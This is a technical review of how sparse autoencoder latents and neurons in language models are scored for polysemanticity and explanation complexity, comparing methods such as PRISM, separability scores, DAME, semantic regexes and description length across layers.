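A latent for misfortune might have the labels "road accidents", "bankruptcies", "heavy defeats", "serious illness" and "storm damage". These are all loosely related, so every pair might have a cosine similarity of about 0.44, which would also be the average. The latent with two clean meanings has the same average, even though those meanings are unrelated. The ten individual similarities would distinguish the two latents, since the misfortune latent has ten middling values while the other has four high and six low ones. A structured explanation, which states each of a latent's conditions separately, would also show the difference.

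Always using five clusters can also make the score depend on how common each meaning is in the corpus. If a latent's two meanings make up 60 and 40 percent of the sampled excerpts, k-means may well give three clusters to the first and two to the second. If the shares are 97 and 3 percent in another corpus, the rare meaning may not get its own cluster, and the same latent's score could rise from 0.44 to 0.80. Because the clustering uses whole excerpts, it can also separate them by topic. A latent that fires on the word "however" would yield excerpts about sport, cooking and law, which may fall into separate clusters. Gemini receives the marked tokens and could still write five similar labels, but it would have to leave out the topic that each cluster's excerpts share.

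PRISM tests whether its labels describe the units. For each label, Gemini wrote ten new texts, and PRISM compared the unit's average activation on those with its activation on 1,000 random texts. The resulting AUC is the probability that a text written for the label activates the unit more than a random text does. On MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, each neuron's best label had an average AUC of 0.85, and all five labels averaged 0.65.

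One control replaced the activating excerpts with random sentences and assigned these to clusters at random. The best-label AUC fell to 0.68 and the average to 0.54. Another control gave each neuron labels written for other neurons, which produced 0.65 and 0.52. The controls show that the labels carry information about the neurons. They also show that the baseline for the best-label AUC should be above 0.5, because picking the best of five labels raises the score even when the labels are random.

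The developers tested the polysemanticity score by comparing each unit's labels with sets of five random labels. A unit's own labels were generally more similar to each other than the random labels were. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose neurons often scored close to the random level. Its neurons may be extremely polysemantic, or Gemini may have failed to find their patterns. One co-author also labelled the clusters for six units and rated how well the labels fitted together. These ratings agreed closely with the automatic scores, but six units are too few to establish much.

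The study's autoencoder latents came from OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 Small (layers 0, 5 and 10) and from Gemma Scope (layers 0, 10 and 20), with about 20 latents per layer. Gemma Scope's latents had the most similar labels of any group at every depth. Across the four models, polysemanticity showed no consistent trend from early to late layers, but with so few latents per layer, only a large trend would have been visible.

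The labels for latents were also much less accurate than the labels for neurons. The best of the five labels for each latent had an average AUC of 0.57 for GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for Gemma Scope, and the averages over all five were 0.51 and 0.43. An existing method that writes a single description for each latent scored 0.57 and 0.58. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* takes the gap between latents and neurons as evidence that neurons yield more reliable interpretations.

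The test may be partly responsible. It averages activation over long texts, and a sparse latent is inactive on many texts of both kinds. When a latent is inactive on both texts being compared, the published AUC formula counts the tie as a failure. This would push the result below 0.5 for latents but hardly affect neurons. Whichever explanation is right, the similarity of five labels is weak evidence about a latent if the labels don't predict when it is active. This makes both the high scores for Gemma Scope and the lack of a layer trend less convincing.

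PRISM also provides little information about weak activations, because it samples only the top one percent. In tests on other parts of the activation range in GPT-2 XL, the best-label AUC was 0.85 for the top quarter and 0.69 for the bottom quarter, which is close to the score for random labels. A neuron's weaker activations may have no describable pattern, or may follow one that these labels miss. Because the procedure works only from texts, it also doesn't measure how a unit affects the model's output.

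### Similarity without an embedding model

Cosine scores also depend on the embedding model, because some models give even unrelated items a high cosine. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, demonstrated this with three image models, for which the average cosine between images was 0.07, 0.33 and 0.52. When they used these models to score how similar a latent's activating images were, the scores rose in the same order, whichever model the autoencoder had been trained on. PRISM uses one embedding model throughout, so this effect doesn't obviously distort its comparisons between layers. But a single PRISM score, such as 0.6, is hard to interpret without knowing what random labels would score.

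Filus and Pokuciński propose an alternative that needs no embedding model. It measures the similarity of two inputs that activate a latent by dividing the number of latents active on both by the number active on at least one. If latents 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active on one image and latents 1, 2, 3 and 5 on another, their similarity is 3/5. A latent's score is the average similarity over many such pairs. A latent counts as active only when its activation is above its own mean. The reasoning is that images of bird wings will also tend to share latents for beaks and feathers.

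Filus and Pokuciński tested the score only on images. In text, a latent for the word "bank" could score poorly because the word appears in many contexts that have few other latents in common, while a latent for one narrow type of legal notice would score well. The score may therefore reflect how varied a latent's contexts are more than how many concepts it represents.

### Overlap and separation on labelled data

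Researchers can check directly whether a unit responds to several classes if people have already sorted texts or words into those classes. Fereidouni and colleagues did this with five datasets, labelled for part of speech, type of named entity, news topic, emotion and encyclopedia category. For each class, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. Their overlap measure is the number of units on every list divided by the number on at least one list.

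For the four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38 percent among Gemma 2 2B's own units, about 18 percent in an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, and lower still in one with about 65,000. The wider autoencoder also had less overlap on the other four datasets.

An overlap of 18 percent understates how much the lists have in common, because the measure divides the number of latents on all four lists by the number on any of them. If each list has 80 latents, of which 37 are on all four lists and 43 are on no other list, the overlap is 37/209, or 18 percent, although almost half of each list is shared. The measure also doesn't count a latent as shared if it is on only three of the four lists.

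A latent shared between classes is not necessarily polysemantic. Ranking by average activation favours latents that fire often, and a latent for the start of a sentence could respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs while following a single rule. The averages also hide weak activations and rare meanings. A second meaning that accounts for one percent of a latent's activations will hardly change its average for a class, and if that meaning belongs to none of the classes, it won't affect the measure at all.

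To make use of activation strength, Fereidouni and colleagues developed the separability score mentioned in the previous section. For a unit and k classes, let fᵢ be the distribution of its activation strengths on class i, and let f̄ be the average of the k distributions. The score is

S = √[(H(f̄) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k]

where H is entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for separate ones.

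Because of the square root, even moderate separation gives a high score. Suppose there are two classes and three activation levels, low, medium and high. The unit's activations are half low and half medium on one class, and half medium and half high on the other. The average distribution has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and each class has an entropy of 1 bit. The score is therefore √0.5, or 0.71, although half of all the activations are medium, a level that both classes share.

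With more than two classes, the score can rank latents misleadingly. Take a latent that activates strongly on sports news and at one fixed, weak level on news about world affairs, business and science. The average distribution has two values, with weights of ¼ and ¾, and an entropy of 0.81 bits. With four classes, log₂ k is 2, so the score is √(0.81/2), or 0.64. A latent with a different fixed strength for each of the four topics scores a perfect 1, even though it responds to all of them and the sports latent is more selective. A small amount of interference can also change the score substantially. If the sports latent's weak activations disappeared, its score would jump from 0.64 to 1, the value for any unit that is active on only one class.

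As with news topics, latents scored higher than Gemma's own units on the other four datasets. The gap was smallest for emotions, where the average score was 0.32 for the units and 0.45 for the wider autoencoder's latents.

The score also correlated with precision in Fereidouni and colleagues' concept-removal tests, at 0.77 when they reduced activations selectively and 0.66 when they switched units off completely. This links the score to an effect on the model, a link that PRISM and the overlap measure lack. However, the calculation pools autoencoders with the models' own units, so some of the correlation may reflect autoencoders doing better on both the score and precision.

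Fereidouni and colleagues intervened only after the last layer, immediately before the model converts the residual stream into predictions, and only at the token that produces the class label. They therefore did not test how latents in early or middle layers affect the output through the layers above them. They also excluded latents that fired on fewer than 10 percent of a class's inputs, because the activation patterns of these latents would have been hard to estimate. This removes latents that respond to a rare part of a class, which are among the most useful products of a wide autoencoder.

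Measures that rely on labelled classes can only detect mixtures of those classes. A latent that activates on football and chess openings looks monosemantic if both are labelled "sport", and one that activates on citations and Korean text goes unnoticed in a dataset that contains neither. Labels can also conflate wording with meaning, as Ait Hou and Hwa showed for word senses. The PS-Eval benchmark applies the labelled approach to individual words with several meanings.

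### Dominance and the ranking test

Averaging over latents gives a latent that fires once in a million tokens the same weight as one that is active on every page. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that this hides the worst cases. They start from what people want to do with latents, which is to attribute a model's behaviour to a list of meaningful parts, or "atomic interpretable units". From this they derive five requirements:

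- Each latent stands for one concept.
- No two latents stand for the same concept.
- The latents together cover all the concepts.
- No latent is permanently inactive.
- Only a few latents are active on any one input.

Their measure of a latent's importance is its dominance, the share of all activation on an input that comes from it:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

A latent's dominance is its share of the total activation on an input. If three latents are active at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Zhang and Wang average each latent's dominance over inputs and use the averages to sort the latents into four equal groups. In the autoencoders they examined, which had 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8 percent of the activation on an input. In most cases, dominance was greater when L0, the average number of latents active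 per input, was lower. Making an autoencoder sparser may therefore concentrate activation in a few latents instead of separating concepts more finely.

They then test monosemanticity through explanations, using DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation). A judge model reads a latent's explanation and three new texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's activation range, and ranks the texts by expected activation. The score is the share of rankings that are completely correct, which would be one in six with random guessing.

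Zhang and Wang designed the ranking to fix a weakness in yes-or-no tests. Their example is a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. If the test texts are a random sample, probably none of them will activate the latent, and a judge given the explanation "Socrates" can get a perfect score by answering "inactive" every time. Detection scoring as Paulo and colleagues use it avoids this problem by deliberately including activating texts, but it can still miss rare meanings. If Los Angeles accounts for 2 percent of the latent's activations, a sample of seven activating texts will include it only about 13 percent of the time.

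Ranking also uses activation strength. In a controlled test on 80 synthetic latents, Zhang and Wang compared a correct explanation with one that swapped the middle and high activation levels. Both explanations agreed on when the latent was active. DAME preferred the correct explanation for all 80 latents. A method that predicts activation in fixed intervals preferred it for 67, and yes-or-no methods preferred it for at most 22.

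Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 autoencoders and over 28,000 latents. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8 percent on average, compared with 64.1 percent for the rest. The gap is small but reliable, and it appeared in 65 percent of the individual autoencoders. It was largest for BatchTopK, where scores rose steadily from 61.5 percent in the most dominant quarter to 69.9 percent in the least dominant.

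Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders had no significant gap, which Zhang and Wang think may be due to their high L0. This matters because Gemma Scope and Llama Scope use JumpReLU autoencoders. The average gap persisted when Zhang and Wang asked for longer explanations, matched latents by how often they fire, and swapped the explaining and judging models. In 210 autoencoders trained on synthetic data, they could compare the latents with known concepts without a language-model judge, and the dominant latents were again less likely to fire within a single concept.

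DAME covers the weak activations that PRISM leaves out, since each question includes a weakly activating text. But like other explanation scores, a DAME score can be high for a polysemantic latent, provided the explanation also includes which meaning activates the latent more strongly. A monosemantic latent could score badly if its activation strength varies for no obvious reason.

Zhang and Wang's description of the dominant latents as those "contributing most to model computation" is also misleading. Dominance is a share of the activations in the autoencoder, and a strongly active latent may affect later layers less than a weakly active one. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their framework's five requirements aren't sufficient for causal claims.

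### Several latents for one direction

Zhang and Wang measure redundancy by comparing the decoder directions of two latents, and count the pair as redundant if the cosine is above 0.7. At that threshold, a dominant latent typically had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. The two latents in a redundant pair can fire on different texts, because their encoder rows can differ. Zhang and Wang describe a pattern they call sharding, in which several latents add nearly the same vector in different contexts. For example, one latent might represent colour in one kind of sentence and another in a different kind.

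Their clearest example comes from an autoencoder with 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M, a small language model. One latent fires on "the", and another fires on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times, so anyone reading the activating texts would write a different, accurate explanation for each. Yet the two latents' decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74.

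Zhang and Wang also tested whether the effects were similar by adding each direction to the model as it ran on 18 prompts where neither latent was active. One direction made a chosen word, "aim", more likely in 15 of the prompts, and the other did so in 16. The overall changes to the model's output had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

A measure that examines one latent at a time would rate both of these latents as monosemantic, and judged by the texts that activate them, they are. But switching off only the latent for "the" would not fully remove its effect from the model, because the possessive latent would still produce nearly the same effect elsewhere. Sharding doesn't account for every pair with similar decoder directions. In a broader sample of such pairs, 21.5 percent fired at largely separate positions, while in 15.3 percent one latent's positions lay mostly within the other's, a pattern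 compatible with absorption. Cosine similarity alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers also have to compare where the two latents fire.

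## What explanation complexity means and how it has been measured by layer

People who say that latents become more complex in deeper layers may mean any of five things:

- **Conditions:** an accurate explanation has to state more of them. "The word 'return'" states one condition, and "the word 'return' in texts about investments" states two.
- **Unrelated concepts:** more of them activate the same latent, which makes it more polysemantic.
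- **Abstraction:** the concept is further from particular tokens, as "a change of topic" is further than "the word 'bank'".
- **Difficulty:** explainers do worse at describing the latent, which researchers usually infer from a low explanation score.
- **Text complexity:** the text that the language model is reading is harder.

Explanation complexity in the strict sense is the number of conditions in an explanation. The other four can change while this number stays the same. For example, a latent that fires wherever a text changes topic represents an abstract concept, but "a change of topic" explains it completely. Another latent might fire on the word "not", except in "not only", "whether or not" and "not least", because more specific latents have absorbed those phrases. This latent follows a single token, yet an accurate explanation has to name the word and three exceptions. Its explanation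 is therefore more complex in the strict sense, even though the topic latent is more abstract.

Explanation scores may not match either ranking. The 32-token excerpts in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline will often be too short to include both the old topic and the new one. The explainer may therefore miss the pattern, and its explanation may score low even though one line would explain the latent. The explanation "the word 'not'" would probably score well without the exceptions, because they are rare and most of the non-activating texts in the test don't contain the word.

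| What activates the latent | Conditions | Unrelated concepts | Abstraction | Likely score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank" in every sense | 1 | 1 | Low | High |
| "Not", except in three phrases | 4 | 1 | Low | High, even without the exceptions |
| Academic citations and Korean text | 2 | 2 | Moderate | High if the explainer notices both |
| A change of topic | 1 | 1 | High | Low if the excerpts are short |

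### Length, vocabulary and the explainer

Word count is the easiest measure of complexity but an unreliable one, because language models pad their explanations. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for the characters "54". The explainer added that they indicate "a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events". This addition makes the explanation much longer without making the latent any more complex.

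The padding can also mislead people. Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI practitioners to use only a latent's explanation to write one text that would activate the latent and one that would just fail to. One latent fired on variants of the phrase "expected to", and its explanation added that the phrase expresses anticipation. A participant therefore thought a sentence that merely mentioned the phrase wouldn't activate the latent, but it did so strongly.

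An explanation can also be short because it leaves something out. Boggust and colleagues describe a latent that fires on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. The explanation "musician" is short, but it wrongly implies that the word "guitarist" would also activate the latent. McCann (2026) similarly points out in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* that one explanation can describe many latents. If several latents share the explanation "legal language", it probably omits what distinguishes them. A short explanation is therefore evidence of a simple latent only if it is also accurate.

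The number of conditions also depends on the explainer's vocabulary. "Days of the week" is one condition for an explainer that can name the category, and seven for one that can only list words. A comparison between layers therefore has to use the same vocabulary throughout, although no single vocabulary is the correct one.

How hard a latent is to explain also depends on the explainer. Boggust and colleagues scored explanations of 520 GPT-2 Small latents, first with GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and judge and then with the stronger GPT-4o. Their clarity score measures whether texts written from the explanation activate the latent more than random texts do, with 0 at chance and 1 at best. Average clarity rose from 0.45 to 0.59 for a standard method that lists each token with its activation strength, but only from 0.71 to 0.73 for another that marks the activating tokens within the text.

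The latents were the same in both runs, so the 0.14 increase came from the models and the prompt format. A decline in scores from early to late layers could likewise mean that explanations of late-layer latents need more conditions, or that the explainer is worse at finding those conditions.

### The complexity of the text

In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) use "complexity" for a property of the text. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate texts from the Pile on a scale of 0 to 10, considering aspects such as vocabulary, syntax, logical structure and the density of concepts. They then trained a linear probe, which predicts the rating from a weighted sum of the numbers in the last token's activation vector. That vector can carry information from the whole text.

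For Pythia-70M, Yao and colleagues trained the probe on 250,000 texts and tested it on 10,000. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings and a root-mean-square error of 1.41 points. A small neural network did only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.74. They conclude that the language model represents text complexity largely as a direction in its activations.

They use the prediction to decide how many latents an autoencoder may activate. If r is the predicted complexity, rescaled so that the lowest score is 0 and the highest is 1, the number of active latents is

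k = 20 + 300 / (1 + exp(−s(r − 0.5)))

where s controls how quickly k rises. A text in the middle of the range gets 170 active latents, an easier text gets fewer, and a harder one gets more. Across eight language models, Yao and colleagues report lower reconstruction error than existing autoencoders achieved at the same sparsity. That supports giving harder texts more latents. Their plots of k rising with text complexity are weaker evidence, because the formula makes k rise with the predicted score.

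None of this measures the complexity of a latent's explanation. A difficult legal text might activate 300 latents that each have a one-line explanation, while "I'm not sure" could activate the latent for "not", whose explanation needs three exceptions. Text complexity also can't increase with depth, because every layer processes the same text. A probe may predict text complexity more accurately from one layer than from another, but that would show where the model represents it, and the latents in that layer could still have explanations as simple as those in other layers.

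### Description length

Information theory defines complexity more exactly, as the number of bits needed to communicate something. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) apply this definition to autoencoders in *Interpretability as Compression*. They imagine a sender who transmits activation vectors to a receiver by listing which latents are active for each vector and how strongly. The sender also transmits the decoder, which the receiver uses to rebuild the vectors approximately. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the lists and the decoder together as an explanation of the activations and prefer shorter explanations, other things being equal. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so for a large dataset the lists take up nearly all of the bits.

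If each activation strength takes B bits and the autoencoder has M latents, the list for one token costs at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ M)

because identifying one latent among M takes log₂ M bits. For an autoencoder at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, Ayonrinde and colleagues use an L0 of 65, a width of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength. Each active latent then costs 7 + 14.6 bits, for a total of 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers in the original vector at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder, because its reconstruction is imperfect.

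At the other extreme, an autoencoder could have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that each text would activate only one latent. The paper calculates that this would take 13,993 bits, but this appears to be a mistake. Identifying the latent takes about 1,999 bits, and the paper seems to have multiplied this by the 7 bits for the strength, although its own formula adds them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, so the ordinary autoencoder still needs the fewest bits, but by a much smaller margin. Neither total includes sending the decoder, which would take an astronomical number of bits with that many latents.

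The formula is an upper bound partly because it charges for the order of the list, which the receiver doesn't need. Suppose 100 of 16,384 latents are active. Naming them one by one takes 14 bits each, or 1,400 bits. Specifying only which set of 100 is active takes

log₂ (16,384 choose 100) ≈ 875 bits

if every such set is equally likely. The strengths would add another 700 bits at 7 bits each.

Those 875 bits identify the active latents on one token without describing what any of them stands for. Identifying a latent for the word "bank" takes as many bits as identifying one whose explanation needs a long list of exceptions. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-language statement would also require interpreting the latents.

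Description length in this form therefore can't show whether explanations become more complex with depth. In Llama Scope, the developers chose the same settings for every layer, so the narrower autoencoders all have about 32,000 latents and an L0 of about 50. The formula gives 50 × (7 + 15), or about 1,100 bits, at every layer, and the result would be the same even if late latents needed far longer explanations than early ones.

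A shorter description of each activation can even require more complex explanations of the latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues show how with two concepts that are each present or absent, here "blue" and "square". Suppose each is present in 10 percent of inputs. One autoencoder has a latent for each concept. Another has three latents that never fire together, for "blue and square", "blue but not square" and "square but not blue". Reporting whether something with probability p is present takes, on average,

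H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits, and each autoencoder's description length is the sum of H over its latents.

| How often blue and square occur together | Two latents: bits | Three latents: bits | Two latents: L0 | Three latents: L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of inputs (independent) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 8 percent of inputs (strongly correlated) | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

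When the concepts are strongly correlated, the three-latent version needs fewer bits, although each of its latents takes two conditions to explain instead of one. When they are independent, the two-latent version needs slightly fewer bits, but the three-latent version still has the lower L0. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the joint latent in both cases, while minimising description length favours it only when the concepts occur together often enough. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend description length as a training criterion for this reason. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the autoencoders with the shortest descriptions learned latents that resembled pen strokes, while sparser ones learned nearly whole digits.

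Their approach suggests a better definition of explanation complexity. They look for the shortest description that keeps the reconstruction error below a set limit. For a latent, the equivalent would be the fewest conditions an explanation needs to reach a set score. Comparing layers on this measure would require the same vocabulary, the same target score and equally demanding tests at every layer.

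### Components and similar negative examples

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, directly address whether explanations grow more complex with layer depth. They start from two weaknesses of automatic explanations, which tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. Either weakness would distort a count of the conditions in an explanation, because an explanation that is too broad leaves out restrictions, and one that ignores polysemanticity may cover two unrelated concepts with a single vague phrase.

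Their first change is to write explanations in a structured format with separate components. For a latent that fires on citations and on Korean text, the components could be "academic citations" and "Korean text". Someone could then check each component against the activating texts and judge whether the two components are related. In ordinary prose, the explainer might combine them as "scholarly or foreign material", which sounds like one theme and would also include French novels.

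Ma and colleagues also use a tree-based search to refine each explanation over several rounds, instead of generating it only once. Suppose the initial explanation is "finance", but many financial texts don't activate the latent. One revision might narrow it to falling share prices and another to company reports. A tree can keep both revisions and extend whichever does better on further texts. A procedure that keeps only one explanation could settle on company reports and never return to share prices.

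The search can correct an overly broad explanation only if some of the non-activating test sentences fit that explanation. Ma and colleagues therefore choose non-activating sentences that resemble the activating ones. Suppose the latent fires only on falling share prices, and a judge uses the explanation "finance" to classify 100 activating and 100 non-activating sentences. The judge accepts all the activating ones. If the non-activating sentences are a random sample, perhaps 3 of them concern finance, so the judge is right 197 times out of 200, or 98.5 percent of the time. If they are similar to the activating ones, perhaps 70 concern finance, and accuracy falls to 65 percent, whereas the correct explanation would do well on both tests.

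Random negatives thus let an explanation with one condition pass when an accurate one needs two. Boggust and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in practice. They compared ordinary explanations of latents in two Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, using activating and random texts for the detection score. Average detection was 0.86 for the autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and 0.85 for the one with about 65,000, but clarity fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Clarity penalises broad explanations, because texts written from them often fail to activate the latent. The wider autoencoder probably has narrower latents, and the explanations didn't become narrow enough to match. Some of its latents may also need more context than the judge included in the texts it wrote.

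Similar negatives can bias comparisons between layers, depending on how similarity is defined. If they are chosen for similar meaning, the negatives for a latent that fires on the word "bank" may be sentences about lenders that don't contain the word, which a judge can easily reject. For a latent that fires on falling share prices, sentences close in meaning are much harder to reject. If later layers have more latents of the second kind, their explanations would face a harder test and could score lower even if they were just as good. Mixing negatives that share words with negatives that share topics would reduce this problem.

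Ma and colleagues report that the structured format and the tree search improve explanations, and that similar negatives expose biases in existing methods. They also say they analyze how complexity and polysemanticity change across layers, but their abstract doesn't say whether either rises or falls, or which language models, autoencoders and scoring they used. From the abstract alone, the study can't be counted as evidence for or against a trend with depth.

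### Counting components at each layer

Boggust and colleagues do report a direction: their descriptions of latents become longer and more abstract with depth. They write them in a small formal language modelled on regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. It has three basic components:

- A symbol matches an exact string, such as "color".
- A lexeme matches the forms of a word, such as "color", "colors" and "coloring".
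- A field matches a category of meaning. The field "color" matches "red" and "blue".

The explainer can put components in sequence, offer alternatives, make a component optional or restrict a pattern to a context. For a latent that fires on times such as "7 p.m.", it wrote the field "time" followed by the symbol "p.m.". A pattern that matches the symbol "color" only in texts about politics would include "politics" as a context. Boggust and colleagues developed the language by examining thousands of latents on Neuronpedia and adding an element when a recurring pattern needed it.

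Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe 1,000 latents per layer in GPT-2 Small and in each of the two Gemma Scope autoencoder widths. They then counted the symbols, lexemes, fields and contexts in each description. The average number of these components per description rose with layer depth. Descriptions with only one component became less common, while sequences and alternatives became more common. Later layers also had fewer lexemes and more fields. They conclude that latents become more complex with depth, both in how much a description has to contain and in how abstract it is.

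This is better evidence than a count of words, because the language allows little padding. The median description was 41 characters long, compared with 139 for ordinary explanations written from marked texts. But more components don't always mean more conditions on a single concept, since sequences and contexts narrow a description but alternatives broaden it. Boggust and colleagues mention a latent described as the field "clothing" or the field "Ernest", which they consider polysemantic. An increase in alternatives could therefore mean that latents in later layers respond to more unrelated concepts.

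PRISM's small samples showed no consistent trend in polysemanticity with depth, which is slight evidence against that reading. A stronger test would count alternatives separately from sequences and contexts, then check whether each pair of alternatives shares a rule. For example, "and" and "or" do, since both are conjunctions, but "clothing" and "Ernest" don't.

A failed description can also look complex. For one latent, GPT-4o-mini produced a list of alternatives that included "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and an arrow. Boggust and colleagues call such descriptions incoherent, but each item still adds to the count. If GPT-4o-mini fails this way more often in late layers, the average will rise even if accurate descriptions of those latents would be short. GPT-4o-mini saw only the ten most strongly activating texts for each latent, so it could include details that those texts happened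 to share.

Accuracy scores at each layer would help distinguish these possibilities, but the paper's main accuracy results average over layers. The structured descriptions scored about as well as ordinary ones on clarity, but 5 to 9 points lower (out of 100) than the better of the two ordinary methods on detection and fuzzing. Boggust and colleagues nevertheless consider them about as accurate as ordinary descriptions. When GPT-4o-mini described the same latent from different samples of texts, it gave identical descriptions only 33.6 percent of the time. Averaging over 1,000 latents removes most of the random variation from the curves, but it wouldn't remove a tendency to add unnecessary components specifically in late layers.

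The rise in fields is also an imprecise measure of abstraction, because "days of the week" and "a change of topic" would both count as fields, although the first is a group of seven words. More fields in later layers may mean that latents shift from single words to categories of words, which is a smaller change than a shift to themes that no particular word expresses.

An explainer may also give an abstract label to a latent that responds to particular words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, investigated latents that supposedly detect reasoning. They injected tokens into texts to test whether the tokens alone would activate the latents, and searched for counterexamples. A later version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that, in the settings studied, sparse decompositions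 can favour simple patterns that occur alongside reasoning. If a latent labelled "reasoning" fires on "therefore" in a recipe and misses an argument without that word, "the word 'therefore'" is a more accurate and much less abstract explanation.

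## The kinds of concept found in early, middle and late layers

Researchers commonly divide a language model's layers into three stages. Early latents track tokens and their positions, middle ones track meaning and context, and late ones track the token the model will produce next. This picture comes partly from studies of neurons. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) cites earlier work that found neurons that track a token's position in the text and others that regulate how confident the model's predictions are.

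If this picture is right, latents should become more abstract towards the middle layers and then less abstract, because a late latent that promotes the word "York" is as closely tied to one token as an early latent that fires on it. Under the alternative hypothesis, abstraction keeps rising to the last layer. Both hypotheses predict a rise over the first half of the model, so only evidence from the late layers can distinguish them.

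Descriptions of what latents respond to mostly support a steady rise in complexity with depth. Boggust and colleagues' structured descriptions became more abstract in later layers, and *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that latents respond most often to single tokens in early layers and to two-token phrases in later ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a similar progression among latents specific to English. In layers 0 and 2, these latents responded mainly to punctuation, function words and short phrases. In layers 4 and 8, they responded to longer phrases and clauses, and by layer 15 their concepts included lists, formal or conversational style, and the flow of dialogue.

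Other measurements suggest that complexity falls in the last layers. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) applied autoencoders from layers 0 and 2 of a model to its deeper layers. The latents' activations dropped sharply in the middle of the model and partly recovered near the output. One explanation the paper offers is that early and late layers both hold details of particular tokens. But *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) found that residual-stream vectors grow longer with depth, which could raise a latent's activation without any change in what the vector represents.

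*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* adds a more direct measure, the share of a latent's total activation that comes from its 30 most activating tokens. On maths texts, this share was lower in the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B than in the early or late ones, so the middle latents depended least on particular tokens. But the measure is biased, because a latent that is active on 30 tokens or fewer always scores 100 percent. The same pattern could therefore appear if latents in the middle layers fire more often.

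### Latents that are active on many tokens

Sun and colleagues give the most detailed account of how latents change by layer, but they cover only dense latents, which they define as those active on more than 10 percent of tokens. They studied the Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 latents for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B.

It was unclear whether dense latents represented anything. They often come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) conjectured that this was a failure of training, with one latent cancelling the other's spurious activations. To test whether training produces dense latents, Sun and colleagues took the activations at layer 25, the model's last, and removed the directions that the dense latents span. A new autoencoder trained on what remained had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions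 of an equal number of other latents didn't have this effect. The dense latents therefore seem to reflect something in the residual stream itself. Latent activations can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent both directions along a line, which would also explain the pairs.

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents with automatic tests.

| Kind of dense latent | Where it appears | How they identified it |
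|---|---|---|
| Position in the sentence or paragraph | Mainly before layer 10 | Rank correlation above 0.4 with the distance from the last full stop or line break |
| Position in the whole text | Throughout | The same test, with the distance from the start |
| "Meaningful words": nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Early layers | Part of speech predicts when the latent fires, with an AUC above 0.75 |
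| The current topic | Middle layers | Steering moves the model's text towards the expected topic |
| Confidence of the prediction | Last layers | The encoder row lies partly in directions with little direct effect on which token comes next |
| First letter of the next token | Dense only in the last layer | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first letter |

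The early entries fit "tokens and position", but not all of them are concrete. No particular token marks position within a paragraph. One latent that tracks this position was unaffected when Sun and colleagues inserted extra line breaks, so it seems to follow real paragraphs and not just a formatting character. That makes it more abstract than a latent for the word "bank", although each has a one-line explanation.

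The topic latents in the middle layers are harder to describe because what they separate varies from text to text. In one text, a pair at layer 12 separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer. In another, it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each side of such pairs while it continued a text, and had a language model judge which side's passages the continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the judge was unsure in only 2 to 5 percent of cases when the passages came from the same text, but in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts.

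Sun and colleagues suggest that these latents work like registers, holding whichever concept is current, but they can't rule out that each one represents a fixed property that is hard to put into words. If the register account is correct, the latents are polysemantic when judged by whether their examples share a common theme, since the casino facts alone would not lead anyone to expect healthcare. The explanations of these latents also depend on how researchers choose the examples. Given five excerpts from one text, a language model explained a layer 12 latent as references to a particular book series. Given five from different texts, it wrote vague explanations such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

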